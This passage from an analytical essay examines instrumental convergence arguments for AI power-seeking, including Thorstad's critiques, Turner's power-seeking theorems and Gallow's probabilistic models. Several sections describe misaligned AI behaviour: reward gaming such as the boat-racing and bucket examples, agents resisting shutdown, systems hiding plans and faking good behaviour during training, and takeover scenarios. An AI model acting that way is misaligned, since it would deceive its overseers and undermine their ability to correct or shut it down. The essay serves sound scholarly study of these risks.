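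This matters for Svarc's argument against Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne, who suggest that more capable agents tend to use more resources in pursuing their goals. Svarc replies that the goals of more capable agents often become more multifaceted too. This supports Svarc's argument only if the additional goals are of the right kind. For example, Svarc says a future system might want to defer to humanity, avoid violent conflict or respect certain procedures. Svarc offers these as possibilities, not predictions, which seems right, since having many goals does not in itself make these particular ones likely.

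Many people would also deny that they weigh robbery against money. They treat robbery as ruled out, however large the sum. A weighted total represents such people badly, and this error becomes important when the possible gains are enormous.

### Which claim does the robbery refute?

Bostrom's formulation concerns the chances of "the agent's goal being realized", with "goal" in the singular. In Thorstad's case, "goal" could mean one of his goals, such as a comfortable retirement, or everything he values taken together.

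If it means one goal among several, the example is a counterexample to the inference. The stolen money would make his retirement more comfortable and would help with many of his other goals, considered one at a time, so goal realisation is true of it. But he does not pursue it, because he is not willing to advance those goals at the expense of the rest.

If his goal means everything he values, robbing the bank would not serve it. A life in which he is richer and has robbed people is worse, by his own standards, than the one he has. So he isn't passing up something useful, and the example bears on the first claim rather than the step from it to the second.

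Even then, the example shows only that money obtained by robbery fails to serve everything he values. He would presumably be glad to inherit the same money, so this is another case of the difference between having a thing and getting it. Permanent control over humanity is different because having it can be objectionable too. Someone who wants people to run their own affairs would not welcome such control even as a gift, unless he could give it back, so for him goal realisation is false of the control itself.

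If the phrase covers everything the agent values, it fits fairly well with Bostrom's talk of maximising expected utility, since a utility function is supposed to include everything the agent cares about. A defender of the inference could therefore say that Thorstad's final goal is something like a good life led honestly, and that the thesis allows this exception because it covers "a wide range of final goals", not all of them.

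This saves the inference from the counterexample, but it makes the first claim harder to establish, because people usually argue for usefulness one goal at a time. The theorem-proving AI that Bales and colleagues describe has a use for money, but it doesn't follow that taking money from a bank would serve a system that wants to prove theorems *and* to obey the law. A defender who establishes usefulness for single goals and then predicts what agents with many goals will do is using "goal" in two different senses.

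The robbery example is also compatible with much of Bostrom's thesis. Nearly everyone pursues money to some extent, which is fairly good evidence that many intelligent agents are likely to pursue resources. Scruples mostly affect how people pursue money and how far they go.

### How far would the agents have to go?

How far agents go is crucial to the argument that AI might be an existential risk, meaning roughly a risk of human extinction or of some comparably bad and permanent loss. Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, a report for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, sets out the argument as six claims about the period up to 2070:

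1. It will become possible and affordable to build AI systems that are relevantly powerful and act as agents.
2. There will be strong incentives to build them.
3. It will be much harder to build aligned systems of this kind than misaligned ones that still look attractive to deploy.
4. Some of the misaligned systems will seek power over humans in high-impact ways.
5. The problem will grow until humanity has lost all its power.
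6. This loss will be an existential catastrophe.

According to Thorstad, people use instrumental convergence to defend two claims. They defend the claim about seeking power by arguing that power is valuable for many different goals, and the claim about alignment by arguing that it is hard to find a useful goal for which power would not be valuable.

Goal pursuit is too weak for this argument. A system that sought a little more computing time, and stopped when its owners refused, would be pursuing resources without threatening anybody. Thorstad therefore thinks the argument needs what he calls catastrophic goal pursuit, the claim that there are things a wide range of intelligent agents would be likely to pursue *to such a degree* that, if they succeeded, humanity would be permanently and catastrophically disempowered. He adds that Adam Bales has distinguished several kinds of disempowerment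 and argued that many could fall well short of an existential catastrophe. So an agent could take a good deal of power from people without going far enough to support Carlsmith's conclusion.

Thorstad's definition probably asks for more than Carlsmith's argument needs, however. Carlsmith claims only that *some* misaligned systems will seek power in high-impact ways, whereas catastrophic goal pursuit is about a wide range of agents. Suppose developers deploy 1,000 systems, each with an independent one-in-a-thousand chance of wanting total control. There is then a 63 per cent chance that at least one of them wants it, though nobody would call one system a wide range. (It would still have to get past the other 999, some of which might be guarding against it.)

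People might also lose power without any single system aiming to take all of it. Software is easy to copy, and Bales and colleagues suggest that a large population of capable systems could gain substantial power by cooperating. They add that people might hand over power voluntarily, as when a military gives an AI control of its drones. If many systems each took or received a modest share of power, people might have little left.

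So the argument could succeed even if catastrophic goal pursuit were false. But it would then need premises about how many systems there will be, how they will interact and what people will give them, and none of these follows from the fact that power is useful. Thorstad is right that ordinary goal pursuit is not enough to establish the argument's conclusion.

### Why might the scruples be missing?

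An obvious reply to the bank example is that Thorstad is a human being with a conscience, and an AI system might not have one. In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, Thorstad calls this the argument from misalignment and finds versions of it in Carlsmith, in Leonard Dung, and in Richard Ngo and Adam Bales. He reconstructs it as follows:

1. Humanity will soon develop and deploy a wide range of misaligned artificial agents.
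2. Misaligned agents would be likely to pursue certain things to a degree that, if they succeeded, would permanently and catastrophically disempower humanity.
3. So a wide range of intelligent agents would be likely to pursue certain things to that degree.

These writers define misalignment differently. Ngo and Bales use the word for goals undesirable from a human perspective. Carlsmith uses it for unintended behaviour caused by problems with a system's objectives. Thorstad mostly discusses undesirable goals, but thinks much of what he says applies to the other definitions too.

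Developers could produce such goals by rewarding the wrong thing. They often can't state exactly what they want, so during training they reward something easier to measure. Bales and colleagues describe a system that was supposed to win a boat-racing game. Its designers rewarded it for points, and it learned to steer in circles, collecting points without finishing the race. Thorstad describes an agent that received rewards for having few *visibly* unwatered tomatoes and learned to put a bucket over its head. The computer scientist Stuart Russell imagines asking a superintelligent system to cure cancer as quickly as possible. Within weeks the system has given tumours to every living person, because this is the fastest way to test its drugs.

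A system can also learn the wrong goal even when it is given the right rewards. Bales and colleagues describe an agent that learned to collect apples and avoid monsters in a virtual world. It also learned to collect shields, which helped against the monsters, and it kept collecting them where there were no monsters. Thorstad describes another agent that learned to open chests with keys. When keys were plentiful, it gathered keys and ignored the chests. In both cases a means had apparently become something like an end, so the agent could pursue it even when it wasn't useful.

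Finally, developers might not notice the problem. Advanced systems are hard to interpret, and a system that wanted to disempower humanity would probably hide its plans because doing so would serve its goal. This second reason is itself an inference from usefulness to pursuit. The inference is reasonable if the system has no scruples, but a system willing to take power might still be unwilling to lie.

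The supplementary page *Instrumental convergence* for *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* says of AI systems that "The issue is not malice, but indifference." In the robbery example, *w* is zero for an indifferent agent, so any gain makes robbing the bank worthwhile.

### From green tea to total control

Thorstad objects that being misaligned is very different from being indifferent. A system that places slightly too much value on people drinking green tea has an undesirable goal and is therefore misaligned, but we would not expect it to conquer the world. If "misaligned" covers systems like this, the first premise of the argument is easy to believe, but the second is not. The second premise becomes plausible only if "misaligned" means something much stronger, and then we can no longer support the first premise by pointing out that training is imperfect.

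He defines two kinds that might be strong enough. In *catastrophic underweighting*, agents regard some kinds of human disempowerment as considerably less bad than we should want them to. In *rapid swamping*, agents value some other goal so much that a feasible degree of success at it could outweigh how bad they consider human disempowerment.

In the robbery example, underweighting means that *w* is too small, and swamping means that the gain is too large. The definition of underweighting is a little too loose, because it includes errors that don't change what the agent does. Suppose *w* should ideally be 0.9 but is only 0.5. The agent gives significantly too little weight to robbing nobody, but it still doesn't rob the bank, because it would do that only if *w* were below 2/7. Similarly, an agent could care much too little about human disempowerment and still care enough to avoid causing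 it.

Swamping also does not guarantee a disaster. An agent might think that a cure for cancer would be worth disempowering humanity for, but still find the cure in a laboratory with everybody's permission. For a disaster to happen, disempowering people must also be a better route to the goal than the alternatives.

Thorstad thinks nobody has shown that ordinary training errors would become this severe. The cancer example assumes that developers give a superintelligent system its purpose as one crude instruction, which it then follows literally. He sees no reason to assume this, since language models already show considerable moral understanding, a claim he supports partly with a short exchange with one. He also expects faulty goals to become rarer as systems grow more capable and encounter a wider range of situations in training. A simple agent that plays with keys and chests may come to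 want keys, but a system trained on text covering nearly all areas of human knowledge is less likely to make that kind of mistake. He says no known example of a wrongly learned goal is close to as severe as catastrophic goal pursuit would require.

Thorstad also borrows a related complaint from earlier critics, that writers often imagine a "wise fool", an agent clever enough to defeat humanity but too dim to grasp the reasons against doing so. He directs this mainly at formal theorems about power. He allows that an agent could grasp those reasons and not be moved by them, but says that this needs an argument. He doesn't think it's enough to say that the agent's moral motivation would be imperfect, since his own is imperfect too.

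Understanding a moral consideration is different from being motivated by it, and this weakens much of Thorstad's reply. A con artist may understand his victims' interests better than they do. As Thorstad says, any current language model can explain why it would be a mistake to collect keys and ignore chests, but a system could give this explanation correctly whether it wanted chests or keys. Moral understanding does make it easier for developers to train a system to do what they mean, because the system can represent what they mean, but it doesn't show that the training will work.

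His best point is that small errors need not have large effects, but the other side disputes this. Bales and colleagues warn that a highly capable system whose motives differ "even slightly" from ours might be like the genies in stories, who grant wishes in disastrous ways. A writer in Nautilus, a science magazine, expects a flawed copy of human values to be mostly harmless in some circumstances, but thinks that more intelligent systems will change the world more and so take it further from what we want.

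The green tea system can show how the effects of a slight error might grow. Suppose it gives a weight of 0.99 to people's running their own affairs and 0.01 to tea. One unit of tea is what people now drink in a year, and each unit counts equally. Disempowering humanity would lower the system's score on the first goal by 1, so it would do this only to gain more than 99 extra units of tea. A system that can affect only one city will never come near that. But a system with the same values that could rule permanently, and make everyone drink twice as much tea as they do now, would pass 99 extra units in about a century.

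This is a case of swamping, perhaps rapid swamping, that began with a misalignment that looked harmless. However, the result depends on the system adding up the value of tea every year while counting the loss of human freedom only once. If it counts each year of lost freedom as a loss of 1, then the 0.01 it gains from tea each year leaves a net loss of 0.99, and ruling for longer only adds to the total loss. The result also depends on the value of tea continuing to grow with the amount. If that value levelled off after 50 units, or if the system treated taking power as ruled out, it would leave us alone however capable it became.

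Greater capability therefore makes systems better at understanding what people want, as Thorstad emphasises, but it also increases what they could gain by ignoring it. Neither side has shown which effect is larger. Thorstad doesn't really need to, because he claims only that the argument from misalignment has not established its conclusion, and he seems to be right about that. But we can't treat the lack of a proof as evidence that catastrophe is unlikely.

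Concern for other people's welfare helps keep Thorstad from robbing the bank, but it could also lead an agent *towards* power, so well-meaning systems might not restrain themselves. Robin Hood robbed people partly because he cared about the poor. The *Nautilus* writer mentions *With Folded Hands*, Jack Williamson's story about robots that protect people from harm so thoroughly that people have nothing left to do. Robots like these care about human beings but not about whether human beings remain in charge.

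Tarsney finds convergence more predictive in the case of nearly absolute power. Such power would be useful for benevolent goals too. An agent that wanted everyone to be healthy and nobody to be robbed could use it to build hospitals and stop robberies. To predict that this agent will not take over, we would need to know not only that it cares about us, but also that it objects to taking over or at least expects us to do badly under its rule.

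### Do states destroy their rivals?

Powerful agents other than people also have mixed motives. Cappelen and colleagues argue that if AI systems become extremely powerful, they will destroy humanity unless something prevents it. The systems might not do this if their goals gave them no reason to, but Cappelen and colleagues expect those goals to conflict with ours, partly because resources are scarce and partly because people plan to control AI.

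Svarc replies with a comparison to nation-states. If states can be said to have goals, we know quite a lot about those goals. States build up wealth funds for the long term, keep armies when nobody is threatening them, favour some people's welfare over others', and often come into conflict. Yet none of this is a serious reason to think that a very powerful state would destroy humanity. To argue for that, we would want a particular mechanism, such as nuclear weapons together with facts about the psychology of the people who control them. Svarc thinks that predictions about AI should meet the same standard.

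In their response, Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne agree that a state can seek power without obliterating all its competitors, since it may care at least modestly about their people. But they doubt that humanity could deter a vastly more powerful AI the way states deter each other. They are also considering a period of thousands of years, over which they think states pose a serious risk of extinction too.

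Deterrence makes the comparison with states less useful to Svarc than the bank robbery is to Thorstad. Thorstad stipulates that he would get away with the robbery, so only his values can be holding him back. When a state leaves its neighbour alone, we often can't tell whether it cares about the neighbour or fears the consequences of an attack. Cases in which one side is almost defenceless are more informative, but they support different conclusions. Italy surrounds San Marino and has left it independent, although other countries' reactions may be part of the reason. The European empires mostly did not leave weaker peoples alone. They rarely set out to kill everyone they conquered, but they did take away the power of those they conquered, which is closer to what Thorstad's definition describes.

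The point about time helps Cappelen and colleagues less than it may seem. A disaster with a one in a thousand chance of happening each year has about an 86 per cent chance of happening within 2,000 years, so over thousands of years even agents that are nearly always restrained could be very dangerous. This is a reason to worry about any powerful agent, including a state, but it doesn't show that AI systems would be especially likely to seek power or to go too far in doing so.

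Cappelen and colleagues ultimately make a more modest claim. They ask how likely it is that an AI will seek power and self-preservation, how likely it is that people will treat it very badly, and how likely a catastrophe would be if both happened. If the answers were 60, 30 and 20 per cent, this route to catastrophe would have a probability of 3.6 per cent. They say that instrumental convergence is only one consideration among several, and that for their purposes it need only lower the probability that alignment succeeds by a few percentage points. This doesn't require catastrophic goal pursuit to be likely. But it depends mostly on estimates of how people will treat AI systems and how those systems will respond, and we can infer little about either from the usefulness of power.

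## Do power-seeking theorems close the gap?

An act can be useful to an agent without being the best thing it could do. An act is *optimal* if no alternative serves the agent's goals better, with costs and risks included. In *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019) set out to prove that keeping options open, and in particular avoiding shutdown, tends to be optimal for most of the goals an agent could have. If they are right, an agent that always acted optimally would usually do these things, not just benefit from them.

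### A robot with three places to stay

Turner and colleagues use a Markov decision process, a standard model of an agent that acts in steps and receives rewards. At each step, the world is in one of a finite number of *states*. The current state and the agent's action determine the probability of each next state. A *policy* is a rule for what to do in every state, and a *reward function* gives each state a number for how good it is for the agent.

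The agent may care less about later rewards. If its discount rate is γ, a number between 0 and 1, a reward *t* steps away counts for γ^*t* of its full amount. At a discount rate of 0.9, a reward ten steps away counts for about 35 per cent. An optimal policy gives the agent the highest expected total of discounted rewards.

Suppose a robot can either shut itself down or enter a room. If it shuts down, it stays shut down and receives that state's reward at every step. The room contains a desk and a window, and at each step the robot can stay at one or move to the other. It cannot leave the room.

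Turner and colleagues treat power as the ability to achieve a range of goals. Let R(s) be the reward for state s, and let V*(s) be the highest total the agent can expect if it starts there. The power of the state is then

(1 − γ)/γ × E[V*(s) − R(s)],

where E is the average over all the reward functions the agent might have, weighted by how probable we think each one is. They subtract R(s) because the agent can do nothing about the state it is already in. The fraction in front keeps the total from growing without limit as γ approaches 1, and turns it into something like a reward per step. If the robot is at the desk, γ is 0.9, and the window has the higher reward of 0.8, the robot should move to the window and stay there. Its future rewards are worth 7.2 in total, and multiplying by 0.1/0.9 gives 0.8 again.

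If each reward is equally likely to be any number from 0 to 1, the robot has a power of 1/2 when it is shut down, the average of one random number. At the desk it can choose between two places, so its power is 2/3, the average of the larger of two random numbers.

But these figures depend on the probabilities we started with. If we were certain that the robot wanted only to be shut down, no state would give it more power than being shut down. Turner and colleagues count permutations to define the sense in which the room *generally* gives the robot more power.

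### What "most" means

For any reward function, we can list every way of assigning its rewards to the states. If three states have rewards 1, 2 and 3, there are six ways. We assume the robot is so patient that it does not mind how long it takes to cross the room.

| Reward for shutdown | Reward for desk | Reward for window | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2 | 1 | Shut down |
| 3 | 1 | 2 | Shut down |
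| 2 | 3 | 1 | Enter the room |
| 2 | 1 | 3 | Enter the room |
| 1 | 3 | 2 | Enter the room |
| 1 | 2 | 3 | Enter the room |

The robot prefers the room under four of the six permutations, and any three distinct rewards would give the same result. Whenever shutdown has the highest reward, swapping its reward with the desk's makes the robot prefer the room. The swap never turns two different permutations into the same one, so the robot must prefer the room under at least as many permutations as it prefers shutdown.

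The theorems generalise this argument. An agent's "options" in a state are the patterns of future visits to states that its possible policies would produce, with later visits discounted. According to one theorem, if the options in one state include a copy of the options in another, with some states relabelled, the first state gives the agent at least as much power under most permutations. The other theorem concerns two acts that lead to regions the agent cannot reach in any other way. If the options after one act include a relabelled copy of the options after the other, the act that leaves more options is optimal under most permutations.

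"Most" here means that at least as many permutations favour one option as favour the other, so a tie counts. Suppose the robot enters the room at the desk, and the rewards are 2 for shutdown, 1 for the desk and 3 for the window. It has to spend a step at the desk before it can reach the window. If its discount rate is below 0.5, it prefers to shut down, and three of the six permutations favour shutting down while three favour staying on.

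The results are stronger for very patient agents. If the robot could settle permanently in any of 100 places, one of which was shutdown, shutdown would be best under only 1 per cent of permutations. Turner and colleagues apply the idea to Pac-Man, a video game in which the player eats pellets in a maze and avoids ghosts. If a ghost catches the player, the game ends in a single final state, whereas a player who survives can still reach thousands of others. Avoiding the ghost is therefore best under most reward functions, even though most of them look nothing like the game's own scoring.

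An act that leads to more power is not always optimal. Turner and colleagues describe an environment in which one path leads to a state with three possible resting places, and another leads more directly to a state with two of the three. With random rewards as before, the first state has a power of 3/4 and the second has a power of 2/3. But the path to the first state is optimal only when the extra resting place is the best one, which happens a third of the time. Otherwise the more direct path is better. So even inside the model, a state can be more useful to have without being worth pursuing, and the theorem about acts needs its own conditions and proof.

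### What the theorems supply

By considering only optimal policies, Turner and colleagues assume two of the five premises needed to infer pursuit from usefulness: that the agent acts on its goals and that it recognises what would serve them best. They take the reward function to include everything the agent cares about, so the agent has no other aims that could outweigh these. Their main contribution is to *derive* the comparison with the alternatives, which Bostrom's formulation left out.

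But they derive it only for the costs and alternatives in the model, and in the robot's world nobody minds if it refuses to shut down. Suppose that refusing works only 30 per cent of the time, and that people otherwise dismantle the robot. There are now four final states and 24 ways to assign them the rewards 1, 2, 3 and 4. A patient robot that refuses can expect 0.3 times the better of the desk and window rewards, plus 0.7 times the reward for being dismantled. Refusing would be the better choice under 16 of the 24 permutations if it always worked, but with the risk it is better under 12 and worse under 12.

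Even this count overstates the case for refusing, because it treats being dismantled as just as likely to be the robot's favourite outcome as its worst. If being dismantled always had the lowest reward, the robot would do better by shutting down under all six remaining permutations. The theorem about acts does not cover this case, because refusing no longer gives the robot a copy of the certain outcome it would get by shutting down. Turner and colleagues acknowledge that irregular chance events can make their conditions hard to satisfy, that many real tasks hide part of the world from the agent, and that the policies machines learn are rarely optimal.

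The theorems do not supply the premise about which goals agents have. Shutdown is best under some permutations, and we need to know how often real agents have rewards like those. Turner and colleagues say that without prior information we should expect an arbitrary reward function to favour seeking power when their conditions hold. But they add that we do have such information, because designers usually try to specify a good reward function. Turner and colleagues still think it may be hard to find one that does not encourage bad forms of power-seeking, but they explicitly deny having proved that superintelligent systems will seek power. Tarsney similarly objects that results with substantial assumptions about goals or the environment give only limited support to a thesis about a wide range of both.

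### Is avoiding shutdown enough?

Thorstad objects that the theorems do not establish catastrophic goal pursuit, which the argument that AI is an existential risk requires. Turner and colleagues show at most that agents tend to keep their options open and avoid shutdown. Thorstad says that shutdown avoidance matters to the argument mainly as a reply to people who think we could switch off a system that was already trying to disempower us, and that it does not explain why the system would try to do so.

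Turner and colleagues conjecture that very patient optimal agents would accumulate resources, to the detriment of any other agents. Thorstad replies that this needs more argument. Taking resources from people might close off options as well as open them because, as Gallow points out, it could leave the agent with fewer others to interact with. It also doesn't help to say that agents seek power in the model's sense, which is just the ability to achieve their goals, because an agent could seek that kind of power in order to drink green tea, save the whales or benefit humanity.

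This is a good objection to using the theorems as an argument for catastrophe, but it is less damaging to Bostrom's thesis. Self-preservation is on Bostrom's list, so a proof that many agents would avoid shutdown would establish goal pursuit for that item. In the 2024 version of his objection, Thorstad describes some of these theorems as establishing goal pursuit for keeping options open and avoiding shutdown. He concedes a lot here, because a theorem about what is optimal under most permutations does not yet show what many agents will do.

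An older model by Tsvi Benson-Tilsen and Nate Soares deals with resources directly. As Thorstad describes it, a superintelligent agent divides the universe into regions and wants the highest total value across all of them. The agent is willing to drain resources from a region whose state it does not care about, and prefers to do so if it can gain more by using them elsewhere. This is closer to the worry about people losing everything. But the result depends on assuming that the agent does not care what happens in the region where people live, and Thorstad disputes that agents would be that indifferent.

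### Dreamland

Thorstad next objects that developers could easily remove the danger that the theorems describe. Suppose they replace the single shutdown state with a large network of harmless states, which he calls Dreamland. Each state might be a slightly different way of counting sheep. The agent can move from any state in Dreamland to any other in one step, but it can never leave Dreamland.

If Dreamland is large enough, its options include a relabelled copy of those in the robot's room, and the theorem about acts now favours Dreamland. With 98 dream states and only the desk and window outside, a patient robot would enter Dreamland under 98 per cent of permutations. Thorstad says defenders of the theorems can accept this result, in which case we could make agents safe by teaching them about Dreamland. They could also reply that a sophisticated agent would see that all the dream states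 are much the same and would value them alike. He finds this second answer more plausible, but it gives up the counting that made shutdown look unattractive, because it is then unclear why each similar way of staying switched on should count separately.

Defenders could reply by counting the *kinds* of thing an agent might care about. Turner and Tadepalli (2022) use a model like this in *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power*. Their example is *Montezuma's Revenge*, a video game in which the player explores a temple and collects keys, swords, torches and amulets. They assign a reward to each kind of item, rather than to every possible screen, and permute those four rewards. An agent that stays in the first room because keys have a higher reward than swords would leave to find a sword if we swapped the two rewards. Adding 98 more rooms that contained only keys would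 not change this count.

I think this answers the objection as Thorstad states it, because the world outside Dreamland offers many kinds of thing that counting sheep does not. But somebody has to decide which kinds to count, and the right choice depends on what the agent can tell apart and care about, which we cannot learn from the theorem.

There is also a practical difficulty with Dreamland, because adding it need not remove the incentive to resist shutdown. Thorstad stipulates that the agent can never leave, but people could still switch off the computer on which it dreams. An agent that wanted to count sheep for as long as possible might first make sure that nobody could do this.

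### What the agent could easily have wanted

A robot that values shutdown at 3, the desk at 2 and the window at 1 will shut itself down. Thorstad's most important objection is that we learn nothing more about this robot by permuting its rewards, since it acts on the values it has. He suggests that the theorems are meant to show that such a robot is *lucky*. On this reading, slightly different training could easily have given it one of the other permutations, so we should expect many robots to avoid shutdown.

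He doubts this, using his own values as an example. He values helping an old lady across the street at 1 and robbing her at −100. Swapping these numbers would make robbery mildly good and helping terrible, but he does not think he could easily have turned out that way. If he could also blackmail her (−150) or murder her (−500), 18 of the 24 ways to assign the four numbers would make some crime his favourite option. Adding more possible crimes would raise this proportion, but it would hardly make him more likely to become a criminal.

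The objection requires only that training does not choose among the permutations at random, not that superintelligent agents are perfect learners with perfect training. The earlier distinction between counting goals and counting the agents that have them applies here, with permutations of a single reward function as the possible goals.

Turner and Tadepalli's theorem does not require agents to be optimal, so it might seem to help. They call a way of making decisions *retargetable* if changing its settings can redirect it from one set of outcomes to another. Suppose we can match each setting under which an agent does not seek power with *n* settings under which it does, never using the same one twice. Then at least *n* times as many settings lead to power-seeking as do not. One of their examples is an agent in Pac-Man's position whose setting is a whole number from 1 to 6. The agent lets the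 ghost kill it if the number is 1 and survives otherwise, so five of the six settings lead to survival.

Turner and Tadepalli speculate that better training methods will be more retargetable. An older learning algorithm called DQN explores *Montezuma's Revenge* so poorly that it never leaves the first room, and no change to the rewards for items would draw it out. A later algorithm, Go-Explore, probably explores well enough that changing those rewards would send it to different places. Developers want methods that can train a machine for many tasks, so they have a reason to build retargetable ones.

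This is a partial answer to Thorstad. If a training method can produce many different goals, different training could have given the robot different values. But developers choose the method's settings, much as a passenger chooses where a taxi goes. Nearly all the addresses a taxi can reach are not your home, but if you ask to go home, you will probably get there. The theorem would still be true if developers always chose the number 1, so that the agent in Pac-Man's position died every time.

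The result also depends on what we permute. Suppose the player in *Montezuma's Revenge* will die at the start unless it climbs down a ladder. It has five actions: up, down, left, right and jump. If the agent simply prefers some actions to others, and we permute those preferences, four-fifths of the permutations make it choose an action that kills it. If it chooses by the final outcome, and we permute its preferences over outcomes, most permutations make it climb down, because it can reach more outcomes by surviving. Turner and Tadepalli discuss this difference and say that an agent retargetable only over actions seems less concerning, but also less useful. So even to predict that an agent will survive, we need to know how it makes decisions.

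### Do the theorems apply after training?

Krakovna and Kramar (2023), in *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents*, address a worry like Thorstad's. They grant that training shapes an agent's goals, so the goals are not a random choice from all possible rewards. They therefore count only reward functions for which the agent's behaviour in training was optimal.

They illustrate this with CoinRun, a game in which training rewarded an agent for reaching a coin that was always at the end of the level. The agent's behaviour was optimal both for the goal of reaching the coin and for that of reaching the end. When the coin was placed somewhere else, the agent ignored it and went to the end.

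Next, they suppose that a trained agent faces a new situation in which it can shut down or continue. Training never covered the states it can now reach, so permuting their rewards does not change how well the reward function fits the training. If a sufficiently patient agent can reach *n* suitable states that it could return to repeatedly, it avoids shutdown for at least *n*/(*n* + 1) of the goals that fit. With nine such states, that is at least 90 per cent.

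This is an improvement because it lets designers influence the agent's goals. But they have no influence over how the agent values the states in the new situation, since the proof assumes that it never visited the shutdown state in training and cannot get back from the new situation to any state it did visit. Training the agent to accept shutdown in similar situations would not change the count, as long as the new states were formally different. Krakovna and Kramar also assume that no reward is negative and that the agent receives the reward for shutdown only once. This gives continuing a built-in advantage, since the agent can collect the reward for another state repeatedly. They list most of these assumptions as simplifications and ask for research into how likely they are to hold.

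Their most doubtful assumption is that training picks at random from the goals that fit, and CoinRun is evidence against it. If training had left the agent with a random reward for every new state, we would expect it to act fairly arbitrarily when the coin moved. Instead it competently went to the end of the level, presumably because it had learned a simple rule that carried over. It was the wrong rule, so this is hardly reassuring about safety, but to predict the mistake we would have had to ask which rules training tends to produce.

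In March 2024, Turner rejected this style of reasoning in *Many arguments for AI x-risk are wrong* (Turner, 2024). The essay mainly attacks a different counting argument, for the claim that ordinary training will produce AI systems that secretly plot against their developers. But Turner also includes both of his papers on power-seeking among "irrelevant counting arguments", and says that he misdirected thousands of hours into proving such theorems. One of his examples is a neural network that learned to add four-digit numbers from 992 practice problems. There are 100 million possible problems, and almost every function that gives the right answers to the 992 gives wrong answers to nearly all the rest. Someone reasoning from a count of functions would therefore wrongly expect the network to have learned nothing general.

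His objection leaves the theorems true, but it undermines them as a guide to trained agents unless we have reason to think training favours different permutations about equally. Commenters on *Many arguments for AI x-risk are wrong* offered several defences. One said that people who use counting arguments about plotting systems do not endorse counting functions in this way. Another argued that if an AI would be unaligned even when its training worked perfectly, we should not expect the imperfections of real training to align it. That would be like hoping a rocket will reach the moon *because* our equations leave out some errors.

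The comparison with a rocket is fair if we already know that the optimal policy would be harmful. We might know this for a particular reward function by working out its optimal policy. But the theorems show only that most permutations of a reward function favour keeping options open, and developers might have chosen one that doesn't.

A more promising reply to Thorstad doesn't rely on permutations. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) argues that training could actively reinforce the goals that lead to power-seeking. Suppose a system wants something its developers would dislike, and understands that they penalise bad behaviour. It behaves well during training to avoid being penalised, and the resulting rewards strengthen the goal that made it behave well. Once it notices that training is over, it seeks power more openly. Thorstad's example of robbing old ladies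 does not address this possibility, because his upbringing did not reward him for secretly wanting to rob them.

The argument works only if the system acquires such a goal, with a broad enough scope, before the rewards can strengthen it. Rewards for good behaviour would equally strengthen the goals of a system that behaved well because it wanted to. The likelihood of the bad goal arising probably depends on the kind of training. Turner's essay excludes systems that developers deliberately train to be autonomous agents. A commenter asked about systems trained for a very long time to achieve specific outcomes in many different environments. Someone conceded in reply that this might well produce agents with broad goals and could be a very bad idea, but said it was still not obvious that it would lead to disaster by default.

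## If we do not know an agent's desires, what should we expect it to choose?

Bostrom's claim about what agents will pursue could be true even if it does not follow from his claim about what would help them, so Gallow also tests the claim about pursuit directly. He grants that Sia has desires and that we know nothing about them. For decisions she might face, he asks which desires would make each option the best one, and works out how likely she is to have such desires. Turner and colleagues counted rearrangements of a robot's rewards, but Gallow uses probabilities, and he lets Sia care about anything, including how she gets what she wants.

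### Drawing desires at random

A "world", in Gallow's sense, is a complete way that history might go. He represents Sia's desires by a function *D* that gives each world *W* a number, *D*(*W*), which is higher the better that world would satisfy her. If *P*ₐ(*W*) is the probability of world *W* given that she takes option *A*, the expected utility of *A* is

Σ *D*(*W*) × *P*ₐ(*W*),

where the sum runs over all the worlds. Sia takes the option with the highest expected utility.

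Since we don't know *D*, we have to spread our probabilities over all the functions it might be. Gallow wants to do this without favouring any kind of desire, so he imposes three conditions:

- We expect every world to satisfy Sia equally well on average.
- Each world is as likely to fall short of that average by a given amount as to exceed it by the same amount.
- Learning how much she likes some worlds tells us nothing about how much she likes the others.

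He counts an act as convergent if Sia's chance of choosing it from *n* options is greater than 1/*n*. This is a weak requirement. If she had ten options, one with an 11 per cent chance would count as convergent, although we should be fairly confident that she wouldn't choose it.

If Sia can either dismantle a city for its metal or dance the Macarena, Gallow's conditions make Sia equally likely to prefer either one. Any desires that favour dismantling the city can be reversed, so that a world three points above the average is now three points below it. The reversed desires favour dancing, and under Gallow's conditions they are exactly as likely as the original ones. Gallow's central result is that the same reasoning applies to any two options in any one-off decision.

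Under Gallow's conditions, any given option has a 50 per cent chance of beating any other. The best option has to beat all the others, so no option can have more than a 50 per cent chance of being the best, however useful its results would be. Gallow does not spell it out, but this means his conditions rule out, before we look at any decision, that Sia is more likely than not to take one particular course of action. Bostrom's claim could still be true of a large group of courses of action that have something in common, such as beginning with gathering resources.

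### Leaving less to chance

With three or more options, some can be likelier than others to be the best. Gallow shows that this depends on how much each option leaves to chance, which he measures by the square root of the sum of the squared probabilities,

√(Σ *P*ₐ(*W*)²).

An option that is certain to bring about one world scores 1. If two worlds are equally likely, the score is √(0.25 + 0.25), or about 0.71, and if three are equally likely, it is about 0.58. A lower score means the option leaves more to chance.

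For this result he also assumes that the values of all the worlds come from the same normal distribution (a bell curve). The expected utility of an uncertain option is an average over several worlds, and an average of independent numbers tends to be closer to the middle than a single number is. An option with a certain outcome is therefore more likely than an uncertain one to be the best of the three, and also more likely to be the worst.

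If Sia has one option of each kind, the chances work out like this:

| What the option leads to | Score | Chance of being the best of the three |
|---|---|---|
| One certain world | 1 | 37.5% |
| Two equally likely worlds | 0.71 | 32.4% |
| Three equally likely worlds | 0.58 | 30.1% |

In Gallow's illustration, which uses three bell curves of different widths, the probabilities of choosing the three options are 38, 33 and 29 per cent. These differ only modestly from the 33 per cent we would assign to each if we knew nothing about the options.

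These results assume that a description of a world includes which choice Sia made. Suppose she can have tea, have coffee, or toss a coin to decide between them. If she cares only about the drink, tossing the coin can never be better than both tea and coffee. But if a world's description also includes how she got the drink, she might enjoy the suspense and prefer the coin. Gallow calls decisions of the second kind "grand world" decisions, and he thinks real decisions are like this. He proves that in such a decision with *n* options, each option has at least a 1/2^(*n* − 1) chance of being chosen, which is at least 25 per cent with three options and 12.5 per cent with four. The worst case is an option whose outcome is so uncertain that its expected utility is almost sure to be average. It is the best option only if all the other *n* − 1 options are below average, and each has an even chance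 of that.

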